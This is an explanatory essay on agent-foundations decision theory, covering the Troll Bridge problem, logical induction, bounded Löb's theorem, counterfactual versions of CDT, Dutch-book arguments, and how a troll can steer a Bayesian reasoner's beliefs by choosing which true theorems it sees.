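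*Passing Troll Bridge* (2018) takes up Christiano's question and concludes that an agent whose prices jump probably does stop crossing. The standard form of logical induction also appears vulnerable, because it limits a trader's bets only by requiring that its possible losses stay within its budget. A trader that buys shares in a proved statement can't lose, so it can buy unlimited shares, and even a tiny trader can then outweigh a rich one that is betting the other way. The agent would therefore be sure to believe a proof of disaster if one appeared, and Löb's theorem requires this link between proof and belief.

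The post removes the link by limiting how many shares a trader can buy or sell at once, even when the bet is certain to win. Here, the agent gets 1 for a safe crossing, 0.5 for staying and 0 for an explosion. A trader with a large budget buys shares in a successful crossing whenever they cost less than 51 cents. As long as it has money, it keeps their price above 50 cents, so the agent crosses. Traders that bet against it lose money on average, because they get at most 51 cents for shares that usually turn out to be worth $1. PA can then no longer show that a proof of disaster would keep the agent off the bridge, so the Löb argument fails.

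This solution assumes that proofs about past crossings don't arrive in an order that favours explosions, and that the rich trader is very unlikely to fall behind opponents that are playing a losing game against it. The post considers the second assumption extremely likely to hold but doesn't prove it. The modified market isn't strictly a logical inductor, because some fast traders could exploit it, but the post says that every theorem in the original logical induction paper still holds.

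In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski objects that this kind of "looseness" towards logic seems unprincipled. Tying prices more tightly to proofs looks like a pure improvement, because it removes a chance for traders to take free money, yet the improved agent stops crossing. The objection is fair, but the solution also limits Demski's own claim, because whether a logical-induction agent eventually refuses to cross seems to depend on how strictly its prices follow proofs. No detailed proof that the standard kind refuses appears to have been published.

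### Learners that don't reason about proofs

An ordinary reinforcement learner doesn't need a chicken rule, because it doesn't consider proofs about its own actions. A troll can still punish it for exploring, but the result depends on what the learner expects at the start.

Suppose the agent explores in 2% of rounds and crosses in half of those. If it begins by expecting +5 from crossing, it crosses by choice in the other 98% of rounds and gets +10 each time. It gets −10 when it crosses while exploring, but its crossings still average about +9.8, so it keeps crossing. If it begins by expecting −1, it crosses only when exploring, gets −10 every time and grows more pessimistic.

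Demski considers this unfortunate but much less serious than Troll Bridge, where the agent refuses to cross no matter what it believed at the start. An agent that uses logical induction can have the same long record of success as the optimistic learner and still stop crossing. Demski also says that a real Troll Bridge problem must give the agent a way out that it fails to take, so the troll that demands a record of safe crossings does not qualify.

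A learner that starts without logic could still become vulnerable to the Troll Bridge argument if experience taught it to trust something like Peano arithmetic.

### Agents that can't find every proof

Every real agent eventually stops searching for proofs, and one commenter under *Troll Bridge* argued that this should let it cross. If "provable" means that PA has a proof of any length, the agent may not have found the proof in step 1, so it could still cross because the odds look good. If "provable" means that the agent can find a proof within its limits, it can prove only finitely many things, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply to such a system.

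Demski replied that a limited reasoner can still apply a version of Löb's theorem to itself, and pointed to a result in Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). Critch measures the length of a proof in characters. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough.

By bounded Löb's theorem, if PA proves that, for every k, p(k) is true whenever it has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then PA proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

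Critch uses this to extend the earlier result about FairBots, programs that cooperate if they can prove that their opponent will. These programs search only for proofs of up to k characters, yet two of them still cooperate if k is large enough. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots would do, and all of them got it wrong at first.

Let p(k) be the statement "if an agent that checks every proof of up to k characters crosses the bridge, it gets −10". If p(k) has a proof within this limit, the agent finds it and becomes certain that crossing is bad. It can then cross only for a reason that the troll punishes, so p(k) is true. This seems to satisfy the condition of Critch's theorem, which means that PA proves p(k) for all sufficiently large k. A single proof covers all these cases, and applying it to a particular k adds roughly as many characters as it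 takes to write k, which is only 40 binary digits for a trillion. An agent with a high enough limit will therefore find the proof. Eisenstat's original post had already shown a similar result for a simple proof-based agent.

An agent with a low limit on its proof search might still cross, and so might one that searches selectively. Demski agreed that a limited search won't always find the right proof. But an agent that crosses only because it missed the proof would start refusing to cross if it had more computing power.

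Another commenter suggested that the agent could stop thinking before it works through the argument, and cross on the reasoning that it is usually sensible and should be fine. Demski answered that the agent would need a reliable way of deciding when to stop. The proof is short, so the agent might find it before making that decision. If it stops much earlier, it has to act on beliefs that haven't had time to become reasonable.

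The commenter then proposed letting the agent erase a harmful line of thought and return to its earlier beliefs. Demski gave an example in which this backfires. A predictor rewards one action and punishes all others, but only if the agent discovers the scheme. An agent that discovers it and then erases the discovery no longer knows which action to take, and the predictor still punishes it for choosing the wrong one.

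### Sound self-knowledge and the queen sacrifice

The agent's defenders can say that it knows itself, since an agent with its code would cross only for a bad reason. Demski first replied with the example of a chess player who rejects a winning queen sacrifice because only poor players endanger their queens.

The commenter who challenged this example pointed out that a similar inference can be sound. A player who has some evidence that the sacrifice works, but no proof, may reasonably distrust it because most queen sacrifices fail. A move can also be evidence about the moves that will follow it. The commenter imagined a chess program in which three subroutines cast votes of unknown weight on each move. One plays well, one tends to vote for moving big pieces, and the third tries to win given how the other two behave.

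Moves A and B both begin a gambit. Playing alone, the good subroutine would win 80% of the time with the gambit and 75% of the time after the safe move C. The clumsy subroutine would ruin the gambit if it had enough weight. It gives most of its support to C, a little to B and none to A. If B wins the vote, the clumsy subroutine probably has a lot of influence, so the gambit will probably fail. The third subroutine should therefore support A and oppose B, even though both lead to the same gambit.

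Demski conceded that it makes perfect sense to expect more bad moves after a bad-looking one, and that the reasoning at the bridge makes sense too if it is of this kind. He still rejected the circular case, in which the move looks bad only because of the blunders expected to follow it, though he had no natural example of anyone reasoning this way.

In the voting program, the weights are fixed before the vote, and the result is evidence about them. Similarly, a proof-based agent's crossing would be evidence about its logic, because it crosses only if it has proved that crossing is good, and only an inconsistent logic would provide that proof. Demski objects mainly to the agent that weighs probabilities, which could cross as a calculated risk and has no prior reason to think that crossing is dumb.

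The proofs support treating the two agents differently. For the simplest proof-based agent, Gödel's theorem leads from crossing to an inconsistency without assuming that Bad is provable. This doesn't work for an agent that weighs probabilities, because it may cross on good odds without having proved anything. For that agent, crossing indicates trouble only once the argument assumes that Bad is provable. The agent's conclusion about itself is correct, but only because the agent accepts it. If it ignored the proof and crossed because the odds were good, it would get +10.

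Circularity can't be the whole problem, because the FairBots also rely on a conclusion that is true only because they accept it. They act on it by cooperating, and both do better as a result. The agent at the bridge, however, reaches a conclusion about an action it then never chooses, so it never finds out that a deliberate crossing would have been safe.

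## May an agent's expectations about an action contradict what it can prove?

The agents that refuse to cross the bridge all expect an explosion once they prove that crossing leads to one. The troll's argument depends on this inference, even though it seems sensible. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski proposes dropping it. Other proposals keep it but control which lines of reasoning the agent follows or make the agent commit early.

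### Two theories of what an action would bring

EDT and proof-based agents both reason according to what Demski calls the inferential theory, in which the agent adds "I cross" to what it knows and works out what follows. Anything it has already proved still holds, so if it has proved "if I cross, I get −10", it expects −10 from crossing.

Under the subjective theory, which Eisenstat persuaded him to take seriously, an agent's beliefs about what its actions would bring are separate beliefs that it doesn't have to derive from anything else. Demski compares this to probability theory, which doesn't tell anyone how likely rain is, but does require the probabilities of rain and no rain to add up to 1. A theory of counterfactuals could likewise set a few rules of consistency and leave the rest to the agent. The basic rule is:

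If "B would lead to A" is true, and the agent does B, then A happens.

An agent can therefore test a belief about crossing by crossing, but it can't test beliefs about actions it never takes.

Demski calls the loosest version of this theory Permissive CDT. "CDT" here covers any rule that rates actions by separate counterfactual beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are about physical causes. A Permissive CDT agent has no chicken rule and never acts at random. It experiments only when the information seems worth the risk, because an agent that forced itself to try everything would eventually press a button that destroys the world.

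### Where the troll's argument stops

The proof for agents that weigh probabilities starts from the assumptions that PA proves Bad (the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10") and that the agent crosses anyway. Since the agent was certain of getting −10 if it crossed, crossing can't have looked better to it, so it must have crossed for some other reason. This inference fails if the agent chooses by separate counterfactual beliefs.

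Demski gives the example of an agent whose counterfactual and conditional expectations are both +10 for crossing and 0 for staying. If PA proved Bad, the conditional expectation for crossing would drop to −10, but the counterfactual expectation could stay at +10. The agent would then cross because it expected a good outcome. The troll doesn't punish crossing for that reason, so the agent would get +10. This means "if Bad is provable, it is true" no longer follows, and Löb's theorem can't produce a proof of Bad. Without that proof, the conditional expectation also stays at +10, so the two expectations would differ only in the hypothetical case where PA proves Bad.

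In this example, Demski assumes the agent already has the right expectations. A usable theory must explain how an agent would acquire them. It must also limit how much counterfactual expectations can differ from conditional ones, because a bookmaker can profit from the difference.

### A bookmaker with no inside knowledge

Demski's first argument for this, in *Dutch-Booking CDT*, uses the story about Death in Aleppo or Damascus. An undecided CDT agent thinks it has a 50% chance of surviving in either city. As part of its choice, it can pay 1 unit for a bet that returns 3 units if it survives. It values the bet at 1.5 units, so it accepts. Once it has chosen a city, it treats the choice as evidence and expects to die. A bookmaker then offers it half a unit for a promise to pay 3 units if it survives, and it accepts this too. The 3-unit payouts cancel out, so the agent loses half a unit whether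 it lives or dies.

Appel objected that this doesn't work in every case where the two expectations differ. Suppose an agent can take a left path worth 0 or a right path worth −10. It would go right only if a cosmic ray disrupted it, which would lose it a further 1,000. Its counterfactual expectation for going right is about −10, but its conditional expectation is −1,010, because going right would mean that a ray had hit it. To exploit this difference as in the first argument, the bookmaker has to get the agent to go right. He could offer a bet that costs 1 and pays 12 if the agent goes right and no ray hits it. But going right is then worth +1, so it becomes the better choice and is no longer evidence of a ray, and the difference he meant to exploit disappears.

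Demski replied with bets too small to affect the choice. Suppose the chance of a ray is one in a million. Before deciding, the agent pays a millionth of a unit for a bet that pays 2 units if a ray hits it and it goes right. This bet is worth two millionths. While deciding, it can collect a tenth of a millionth by promising to pay 2 units in the same case. It accepts because it is about to go left and so thinks it will never have to pay. It loses nine tenths of a millionth whatever happens.

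The repair requires the agent to assume that choosing left guarantees going left. If it realises that a ray could still override its choice, it will see that the promise lowers its average payoff by two millionths, and refuse.

In 2020 Demski published a more general version, which applies to any action if the agent gives it a positive probability and the two expectations for it differ. For example, an agent might face Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. Before choosing, the agent thinks it is equally likely to take one box or both. Holding the contents fixed, it expects $6 from taking both. But if it takes both, the opaque box will be empty and it will get $1.

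The bookmaker sells a contract that is void if the agent takes one box. If the agent takes both, the contract pays $6 minus whatever the boxes contained. The agent therefore receives $5 if the opaque box was empty and owes $5 if it was full.

1. Before choosing, the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that it will take both boxes and collect $5. It values the contract at $2.50 and buys it for $1.
2. While choosing, it holds the contents fixed. If it takes both boxes, it seems equally likely to receive $5 or owe $5. If it takes one box, the contract is void. The contract now seems worthless either way, so the agent sells it back for 50 cents.
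3. It has lost 50 cents whichever choice it makes.

The seller in Oesterheld and Conitzer's Adversarial Offer has to predict the buyer, but this bookmaker only needs to know the agent's probabilities and expectations, which the agent also knows. The most he can charge for the contract is the probability of the action multiplied by the difference between the two expectations, here 0.5 × $5 = $2.50, so he can gain less from actions that are less likely.

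An agent that is certain what it will do avoids the loss. If it knows it will take both boxes, it expects the opaque box to be empty, so both of its expectations for taking both are $1. Its expectations for taking one box still differ, but it won't pay for a contract about something it is sure not to do. Demski accepts this limit but replies that agents with limited computing power often don't know what they will choose, and that a decision theory should also advise them well. His reply is reasonable, but it means the argument is stronger against agents still working out their choice than against a two-boxer that is already certain of its choice.

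Demski wants the two expectations to agree about actions the agent might really take, without the agent calculating one from the other. He doesn't conclude that agents should simply follow EDT, because EDT fails at Troll Bridge.

### Learning from actions the agent has taken

Experience might bring the expectations into agreement. Demski tests this with a repeated version of the same Newcomb problem. The agent forms its counterfactual beliefs using a logical-induction market, where most of the money backs a physical hypothesis, under which the contents of the boxes don't depend on the agent's choice. A smaller trader backs a logical hypothesis, under which taking one box always pays $10 and taking both always pays $1.

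If everyone can foresee the agent's choice, both hypotheses predict the same payoff for it, so the round teaches the agent nothing. Suppose instead that the market gives each choice a probability of 50%. Because the physical hypothesis dominates, the prices change like this:

| Share that pays | Price before the choice | Price if the agent takes one box | Price if the agent takes both |
|---|---|---|---|
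| What one box would yield | $5 | $10 | $0 |
| What both boxes would yield | $6 | $11 | $1 |

The trader who backs the logical hypothesis buys the first share for $5, expecting it to be worth $10, and sells the second for $6, expecting it to be worth $1. If the agent takes one box, the trader gains $5 on the first share but loses $5 on the second, because the market now prices the second share as if the opaque box was full and taking both would have yielded $11. If the agent takes both boxes, the trader gains $5 on the second share and loses $5 on the first. The trader is right about the chosen action every time but never makes a profit, so the agent may never learn to take one box.

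Eisenstat once defended this outcome. An agent that takes one box only as an experiment might suspect that the predictor fills the box for experiments but would leave it empty if the agent took one box for the money. The agent could never rule this out by experimenting. Demski is reluctant to accept the defence, because an agent should be able to learn from experiments that a ten-dollar bill is worth more than a five-dollar one.

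He suggests refunding bets about actions that the agent doesn't take. The trader would then gain $5 in either case, and the logical hypothesis would win. Ordinary conditional probabilities have this refund property, but they also follow proofs. The usual formula is:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

If PA proves that crossing leads to an explosion, the probability of crossing safely is zero, so the formula assigns no chance to a safe crossing even after a thousand of them. Demski would instead let traders buy and sell the refundable bet directly, so its price could depend on the record of past crossings. The agent would probably still need a chicken rule, but it could also cross for a good reason, namely that this price was high. He admits this is radical, because even philosophers who reject the formula as a definition accept it when P(B) isn't zero.

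Demski calls his goal Restrictive CDT. It would have rules strict enough to make counterfactual and conditional expectations converge when the agent gets good feedback, but not so strict that a proof could determine what the agent expects. He hasn't found a set of rules that meets both conditions.

### The charge of ignoring conclusive evidence

A commenter under *Troll Bridge* objects that such an agent could prove that crossing yields −10 and still cross, expecting to do well. If it ignores conclusive evidence there, it might also hold false expectations in unrelated situations.

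Demski accepts this as "precisely the sacrifice I'm making" to solve the problem. He argues that any solution must involve something similar, because an agent whose expectations always follow its proofs will fall for the troll's argument. He adds that the agent's expectation would be wrong in logic but not in reality. It would be wrong in reality only if the agent crossed and got a different result from the one it expected, and an agent that has safely crossed many similar bridges has evidence that this won't happen.

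His other reply is that the agent would never see the proof. If it crosses and the bridge holds, Bad is false, so PA can't prove Bad as long as PA proves only truths. The agent only has to be one that would cross even if there were such a proof, and it never has to dismiss a proof it has found.

This answers the objection for actions the agent takes, but not for those it rejects. If an agent without a chicken rule proves that it will take the $10 bill, it has to ignore the spurious proof that taking the $5 bill would bring a million dollars. But if it reads a machine's code and proves that pressing a button would flood the building, it should be able to rely on that proof without ever pressing the button.

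Demski's theory lets the agent act on the proof about the button and ignore the one about the $5 bill, but it doesn't yet explain how to tell them apart. The proof about the bill depends on the agent's own decision, while the proof about the button depends only on the machine. Garrabrant tried to capture this sort of difference with a conjecture about proof lengths, but Eisenstat found a counterexample.

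### Stopping or undoing a line of thought

Another way to protect the agent is to prevent it from reaching the proof. The same commenter suggests giving it an extra action, "stop thinking about this", which it would evaluate like any other action.

An ordinary EDT agent can't choose to stop a harmful line of thought, because it has no expected values to compare until it finishes its calculations. An agent that uses logical induction can, because its prices give it expected values at every stage. But it must still stop in time, and as Demski points out, if it wrongly decides that a line of thought is harmful, it may never discover the mistake.

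If the agent can undo thoughts instead, it shouldn't undo every thought that lowers its expected payoff, because then it would ignore all bad news. The commenter would therefore let the agent choose its own rule for what to undo, and expects that a rule covering only Troll Bridge proofs would work.

Demski replies that if the agent returned to exactly its earlier state, it would find the same proof again. It therefore needs some instruction to avoid that line of reasoning, and it may infer from the instruction what it was supposed to forget. If it does forget completely, it has no defense against the predictor who punishes agents for having discovered his scheme. The commenter's objection to Demski also applies here, because an agent that discards a valid proof is ignoring conclusive evidence too.

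### Choosing a policy before reasoning further

The agent could also commit to a policy before it has learned too much. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski's agent chooses its policy using the early prices of a logical-induction market. Like a UDT agent, it acts as it would have wanted to before learning certain facts, but here the facts can be mathematical.

Suppose the predictor in counterfactual mugging uses a distant digit of π instead of a coin. A market that has run only briefly can't calculate the digit, so paying still looks like a good policy, and the agent pays even after it works out that it has lost. In XOR Blackmail, the early market's prices show that a policy of paying doesn't make termites less likely, so the agent refuses.

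The method also helps when the agent can calculate exactly what the predictor will do. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem has little computing power, and fills the opaque box if it is at least 95% confident that the agent will take only that box. If the agent calculates the predictor's decision before choosing, taking both boxes looks better, so the predictor learns to expect that and leaves the opaque box empty. An agent that chooses its policy before it can do the calculation commits to taking only the opaque box and gets the larger prize.

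These successes depend on when the agent commits to a policy. If it waits until it can calculate the digit of π, it refuses to pay, but if it commits much earlier, its beliefs may be too crude to support a sensible policy. Demski knows of no principled way to choose when to commit, and he calls the method "a dirty trick". The agent must also keep its policy, even if more thought would have led to a better one.

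According to Demski's sketch, committing to a policy earlier only postpones the agent's refusal to cross at Troll Bridge, unless the early stage never gets longer. In that case, the agent keeps choosing its policies with crude beliefs.

### Work on logical counterfactuals since 2014

Researchers have tried for years to say what would follow if a program did something it provably doesn't do. Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* examines one approach that uses dependence graphs and another that uses proof search. The graphs require someone to decide what depends on the agent's program, and proof search can produce spurious proofs.

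Jessica Taylor's *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* considers an agent that uses ordinary "if" statements before it knows what it will do. Once someone knows the choice, every such statement about the rejected actions is trivially true. Two agents with different computing power may therefore disagree about whether a choice was good. This approach probably also needs a version of the chicken rule to block spurious proofs, which would leave it exposed to the troll.

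*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) studies learning agents whose policies may depend on one another. Game theorists usually assume that if one player changes policy, the others keep theirs. The paper replaces this assumption with an explicit description of how the policies are related, and gives an example in which two players can rationally cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. But the modeller has to supply that description, so to apply the method to Troll Bridge, they would have to decide in advance whether PA's consistency depends on the agent's choice, which is the question in dispute.

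Logicians study a related problem about counterpossibles, which are claims about what would be true if something impossible happened. On Lewis's standard account, all such claims are trivially true, but other logicians want some of them to be false. *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026) is part of this debate. A logic that makes some counterpossibles false could help an agent reject spurious proofs, but the agent would still need to know which ones are false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019, revised August 2025) says "deep unanswered questions" remain about counterfactuals in general.

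### What would settle the matter

A precise version of Restrictive CDT would strongly support Demski's position. He would need to prove that its counterfactual expectations converge to the conditional ones with enough feedback, and that an agent certain of everything it has proved still crosses the bridge. The rules should also make the agent heed the proof about the flooding button. Nobody appears to have published such a result. One commenter under *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* outlined a theory under which an agent is supposed to cross the bridge and avoid the Dutch book, but said that it was not fully formalised and had no account of learning.

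The convergence proof would probably have to assume that no action is a trap, because an agent can't safely learn the value of an action that might be disastrous. Demski suggests that a person could tell an AI system what an untried action would have led to. People couldn't do this for every decision, but they could focus on expectations that look badly wrong.

A negative result would be just as informative. Someone might prove that any rules strict enough to protect an agent from the bookmaker also permit the troll's argument against crossing. Designers would then have to choose between agents that can lose money to a bookmaker and agents that refuse to cross a safe bridge.

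## Can an agent's beliefs be steered by true statements alone?

The troll at the bridge manipulates the agent by controlling the payoff for crossing. Another troll could leave the payoffs alone and only choose which true theorems an agent sees, and in what order. Demski proved in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* (2016) that this is enough to steer the beliefs of a large class of reasoners. The troll can make such a reasoner almost certain that a sentence is true, then almost certain that it is false, and keep switching it back and forth for as long as the troll likes.

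These reasoners give every mathematical sentence a probability and meet four conditions:

- A program can calculate the probabilities.
- The probabilities respect the basic logic of "and", "or" and "not".
- No theorem of PA starts with a probability of zero.
- The reasoner is Bayesian, which means that when it learns a sentence s, its new probability for any sentence x is its old P(x | s).

The reasoner need not be certain of everything PA proves, since no real agent could be.

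### How a true theorem can mislead

Suppose x is a sentence that nobody has yet proved or refuted, and the reasoner gives it a probability of 50%. The troll picks a theorem t that the reasoner doesn't recognise as a theorem and considers 50% likely whether or not x is true. Because t is a theorem, "if x, then t" is a theorem too. The troll shows the reasoner only "if x, then t".

| Possibility | Before | After learning "if x, then t" |
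|---|---|---|
| x and t | 25% | 33% |
| x but not t | 25% | 0% |
| Not x | 50% | 67% |

The probability of x falls from 1/2 to 1/3, although t is unrelated to x. The reasoner has learned that x has a consequence it thought only 50% likely, which rules out half of the ways x could be true. Demski compares this to learning about the Banach–Tarski paradox, a theorem that one can divide a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. The proof relies on the axiom of choice, a standard assumption of set theory, so someone who finds the result absurd may start to doubt the axiom.

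The odds of x have gone from 1:1 to 1:2. A second theorem of this kind brings them to 1:4 (a probability of 20%), and ten in total bring them to 1:1024 (about 0.1%). To raise the odds instead, the troll shows theorems of the form "if not x, then t", each of which doubles them. Twenty of those raise the probability from 0.1% to 99.9%.

The effect depends on the troll not revealing that t is a theorem by itself. If it did, the probability of x would go back to 50%. But the troll never runs out of new theorems. Demski shows that for some sentences it can keep the probability moving up and down forever, even if it can only insert extra proofs into a series that the reasoner was going to see anyway.

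A suitable t always exists. Suppose the reasoner gave every theorem a probability above 50% given x. It would then give every refutable sentence a probability below 50%, because the negation of a refutable sentence is a theorem. A program could use these probabilities to tell theorems from refutable sentences, which is impossible. So at least one theorem has a probability of 50% or less given x, and the troll can use it to at least halve the odds of x.

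The 50% figure affects only the speed. A commenter on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* (2018), Demski's hand-drawn presentation of this work, gives an example in which x starts at 80%, with 50% on "x and t" and 30% on "x but not t". Ruling out "x but not t" still lowers x to 50/70, or about 71%.

This simple version of the proof is mainly Garrabrant's. Demski's theorem is about reasoners that learn "PA proves s" instead of s, and the troll can manipulate them in much the same way. He worries less about outside trolls than about reasoners misleading themselves, because an agent searching for proofs could happen to find them in a bad order. The agent could then be confidently wrong about a sentence until somebody proves or refutes it.

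### How the swings cost money

Suppose the reasoner will buy or sell shares that pay $1 if x is true, at a price set by its current probability for x. For simplicity, assume that each of the troll's theorems exactly halves or doubles the odds.

1. The troll shows two theorems that lower x from 50% to 20%, and buys a share for 20 cents.
2. It shows four theorems that raise x to 80%, and sells the share back for 80 cents.
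3. It shows four theorems that lower x to 20% again, and returns to buying.

The reasoner loses 60 cents in each round, whether x is true or false. Each trade looks fair to the reasoner at the time, and it could have avoided the loss by refusing to trade. This is a Dutch book that needs no false statements and no prediction of what the reasoner will do.

### Why predicting the troll doesn't help

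The obvious defence is to consider who is choosing the theorems. Someone who sees only blue balls from a pit learns little about the other colours if she knows a friend is picking out the blue ones. Similarly, a reasoner that expected the troll's next theorem would hardly change its beliefs on seeing it.

Each theorem of the form "if x, then t" multiplies the odds of x by the probability the reasoner gave to t, assuming x and everything it had already seen. Good predictions bring this factor close to 1, but it also has to approach 1 quickly to keep the odds from shrinking towards zero. The factors 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on multiply to about 0.89, so they would lower the odds only slightly. The factors 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on also approach 1, but the first 99 multiply to 1/100, and the product keeps shrinking towards zero.

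Demski sketched a proof that the factors can't approach 1 quickly enough if x is undecidable (PA can neither prove nor refute it) and the troll works through every theorem of PA. The product of the factors is the probability, assuming x, that all the theorems used so far are true. If it stayed above some positive number forever, the reasoner would give a positive probability to all of PA's theorems being true together. A program could then use the reasoner's probabilities and random coin tosses to generate, with positive probability, a consistent theory that includes PA and settles every sentence of arithmetic. No program can do that, so the product must shrink to zero.

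A single, predictable troll can therefore steer the beliefs of every reasoner of this kind, even one with far more computing power than the troll. The reasoner could escape by predicting the troll only if it used probabilities that no program can calculate, violated basic logic, or stopped short of certainty about even simple patterns. It can also protect itself by proving theorems before the troll shows them, since the troll then teaches it nothing new. But if it chooses what to prove by guessing the troll's next move, the troll still controls the order in which it learns the theorems.

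### Eisenstat's untrollable prior

Demski left open whether some additional information could protect a Bayesian reasoner. Eisenstat found that it could, and Demski presented the solution in *An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018). It starts by giving every sentence a positive share, written μ, so that all the shares add up to 1. It then builds an endless list:

1. Draw a sentence at random, with a probability equal to its share.
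2. If basic logic shows that it contradicts the sentences already on the list, discard it and draw again.
3. Otherwise, add it to the list and draw the next one.

The probability of x is the chance that x appears anywhere on the list. Demski had already used such lists to define probabilities. Eisenstat's new idea was to treat the list as the order in which the reasoner sees the sentences. When the reasoner sees a proof of s, it updates on "s is the next sentence on the list", which is a stronger claim than "s is true". It still treats all later sentences as random draws.

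This means that x always has a chance of coming next, unless the sentences so far have already settled it. Until then:

μ(x) ≤ P(x) ≤ 1 − μ(not x)

In a simplified example, x and "not x" each have a share of 10%, t and "not t" each have 5%, and no other sentences matter. The probability of x starts at 50%. After the reasoner sees "if x, then t", drawing "not t" would also rule out x. Of the four sentences, x and "not x" each have a 1/3 chance of being drawn first, and t and "not t" each have a 1/6 chance. If t is drawn first, x and "not x" are again equally likely. The probability of x is now 1/3 + (1/6 × 1/2) = 5/12, or about 42%. The Bayesian's probability in the earlier example dropped to 33% and would keep falling, but this reasoner's can't go below 10%.

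The swings in the reasoner's beliefs must also die out. For any sentence x, some finite set of sentences has so much of the sampling probability that x or "not x" will almost certainly be drawn before any sentence outside the set. The reasoner eventually finds every logical connection within this set that it will ever find. After that, theorems about other sentences hardly change the probability it assigns to x.

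The probability of every sentence therefore converges, even if a troll chooses the order in which the reasoner sees sentences. The final probabilities depend only on which sentences the reasoner eventually sees. If these include all of PA's theorems, each theorem ends up with probability 1. A program can calculate the probabilities to any accuracy, although checking a set of sentences for contradictions can take exponential time.

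### Strong protection for only a few sentences

Because the shares add up to 1, no more than ten sentences can have a share of 10% or more, and no more than a thousand can have 0.1% or more. A commenter under Demski's illustrated version objects that the limits rule out unacceptable swings for only finitely many sentences, however one defines "unacceptable". If x and "not x" each have a share of one in a million, the limits still allow the probability of x to move between 0.0001% and 99.9999%. The commenter finds it unnatural to protect a few sentences when mathematics has many infinite families of sentences that seem essentially alike.

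This is a serious limitation. The agent's probability for every sentence still converges, so a troll can't keep it swinging forever, but the proof gives no limit on how long the swings might last.

Another commenter calls the method "a bit cheaty" because the reasoner never learns anything about how the troll selects theorems. Even after a thousand carefully chosen theorems, it still expects the next one to be drawn at random. This assumption protects it, but also prevents it from learning useful patterns in the order of proofs.

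### What logical induction guarantees

Demski had wanted reasoners to update on proofs in a Bayesian way because an agent that plans ahead should approve of how its later self will respond to proofs. In *Questioning GLS-Coherence* (2016), he concluded that such approval doesn't require Bayesian updating. An agent can trust its later beliefs without being able to predict how it will reach them, much as a client can decide to rely on an accountant's figures before seeing them.

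Logical induction uses this freedom. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) requires only that no fast trader in the market can make unlimited profits at limited risk. A trader is fast if its computing time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

They show how to build such a market for any order of proofs that a program could produce. This includes an order chosen by a troll that is itself a program and reacts to the prices. The requirement has several consequences:

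- The price of every sentence converges. If a price kept moving between 20 and 80 cents, a simple trader could buy low and sell high forever, as the troll did above.
- In the limit, every theorem has a probability of 1 and every refutable sentence has a probability of 0. Undecidable sentences end up strictly in between.
- If a fast program can list a series of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1, even if proving it would take far longer than n days.

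The final probability of an undecidable sentence is at least C × 2^(−κ), where C is a fixed constant and κ is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the sentence. This lower limit is similar to the one in Eisenstat's method, and it is also extremely small for most sentences.

The algorithm requires an enormous amount of computation. Each day, it combines a growing number of traders into one mixture. It searches possible lists of prices until it finds one at which the mixture can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n, whichever sentences turn out to be true. The mixture's total gains therefore never reach $1. To check a single list of prices for 30 sentences, the algorithm may have to consider more than a billion combinations of true and false. Garrabrant and his co-authors call the result "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

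### Reasoners with limited time

Eisenstat's method and logical induction both prevent endless manipulation, so Demski's theorem doesn't imply that every reasoner a computer could run is open to it. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to people, who don't update exactly by Bayes' rule when they see a proof. Demski's theorem gives no estimate of how long a troll would need. Finding a theorem that halves the odds could take a very long search, and working through all the theorems in order might move the probability only slowly. But a single well-chosen theorem can still distort a belief, as the drop from 50% to 33% shows.

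The guarantees of logical induction are also weak over short periods. *Logical Induction* proves that the market would still meet the requirement if someone set every price to zero on day 23, because changes on finitely many days don't matter. The algorithm does limit each trader's winnings, but the limit is loose. According to the inequalities in the proof, the kth trader on the algorithm's list, with a budget of b dollars, wins less than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. For the thirtieth trader with a budget of $1, this limit is about $6.4 billion. Real losses might be far smaller, but the theory doesn't guarantee this.

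Traders with more computing power can do better still. They can't profit forever from swings in one sentence's price, because the price settles, but they may keep winning on new sentences whose truth they can calculate first. Some vulnerability of this kind seems unavoidable. Garrabrant and his co-authors note that the traditional standard for avoiding Dutch books is too strict for any limited reasoner, because a bookmaker can win by knowing one logical fact that the customer doesn't.

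Limits on computation can impair learning even when nobody selects the evidence. *Mechanical Turkeys* (Belot 2024) considers agents that try to predict a series of zeros and ones from a known, countable family of possibilities. Bayesian learning always works if computational limits are ignored, but becomes severely limiting when they are taken into account.

A long-run guarantee is therefore little help to an agent that has to make one irreversible decision tomorrow. Logical induction also doesn't specify how the agent should use its probabilities, and an agent that relies on it may still refuse to cross Troll Bridge.

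## Do highly capable AI systems keep such weaknesses?

Casper argues that nobody should count on highly capable AI systems learning to refuse the tricks that exploit them, because a system could be excellent at almost everything and still keep a flaw that causes trouble only in rare situations. If these systems do learn, as people usually do after repeatedly losing money to the same trick, adversaries may soon find little left to exploit.

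### The argument that capable systems avoid exploitation

*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) reconstructs and then criticises an argument inspired by Omohundro and Yudkowsky. According to the argument, developers work hard to make AI systems competent, the market favours the systems that perform best, and AI will probably help to improve later systems. An agent that accepts a series of trades ending in a certain loss is less competent than it could be, so these pressures should remove the habit. The argument also includes the claims that agents are safe from such trades only if their preferences meet four conditions, and that any agent that meets them behaves as if it maximises expected utility.

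Bales points out that nobody has shown that violating continuity, one of these conditions, leads to a certain loss. An agent that violates it might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of disaster, and also pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-trillion risk. The second payment may be unwise, but it still buys the agent a slightly lower risk of disaster.

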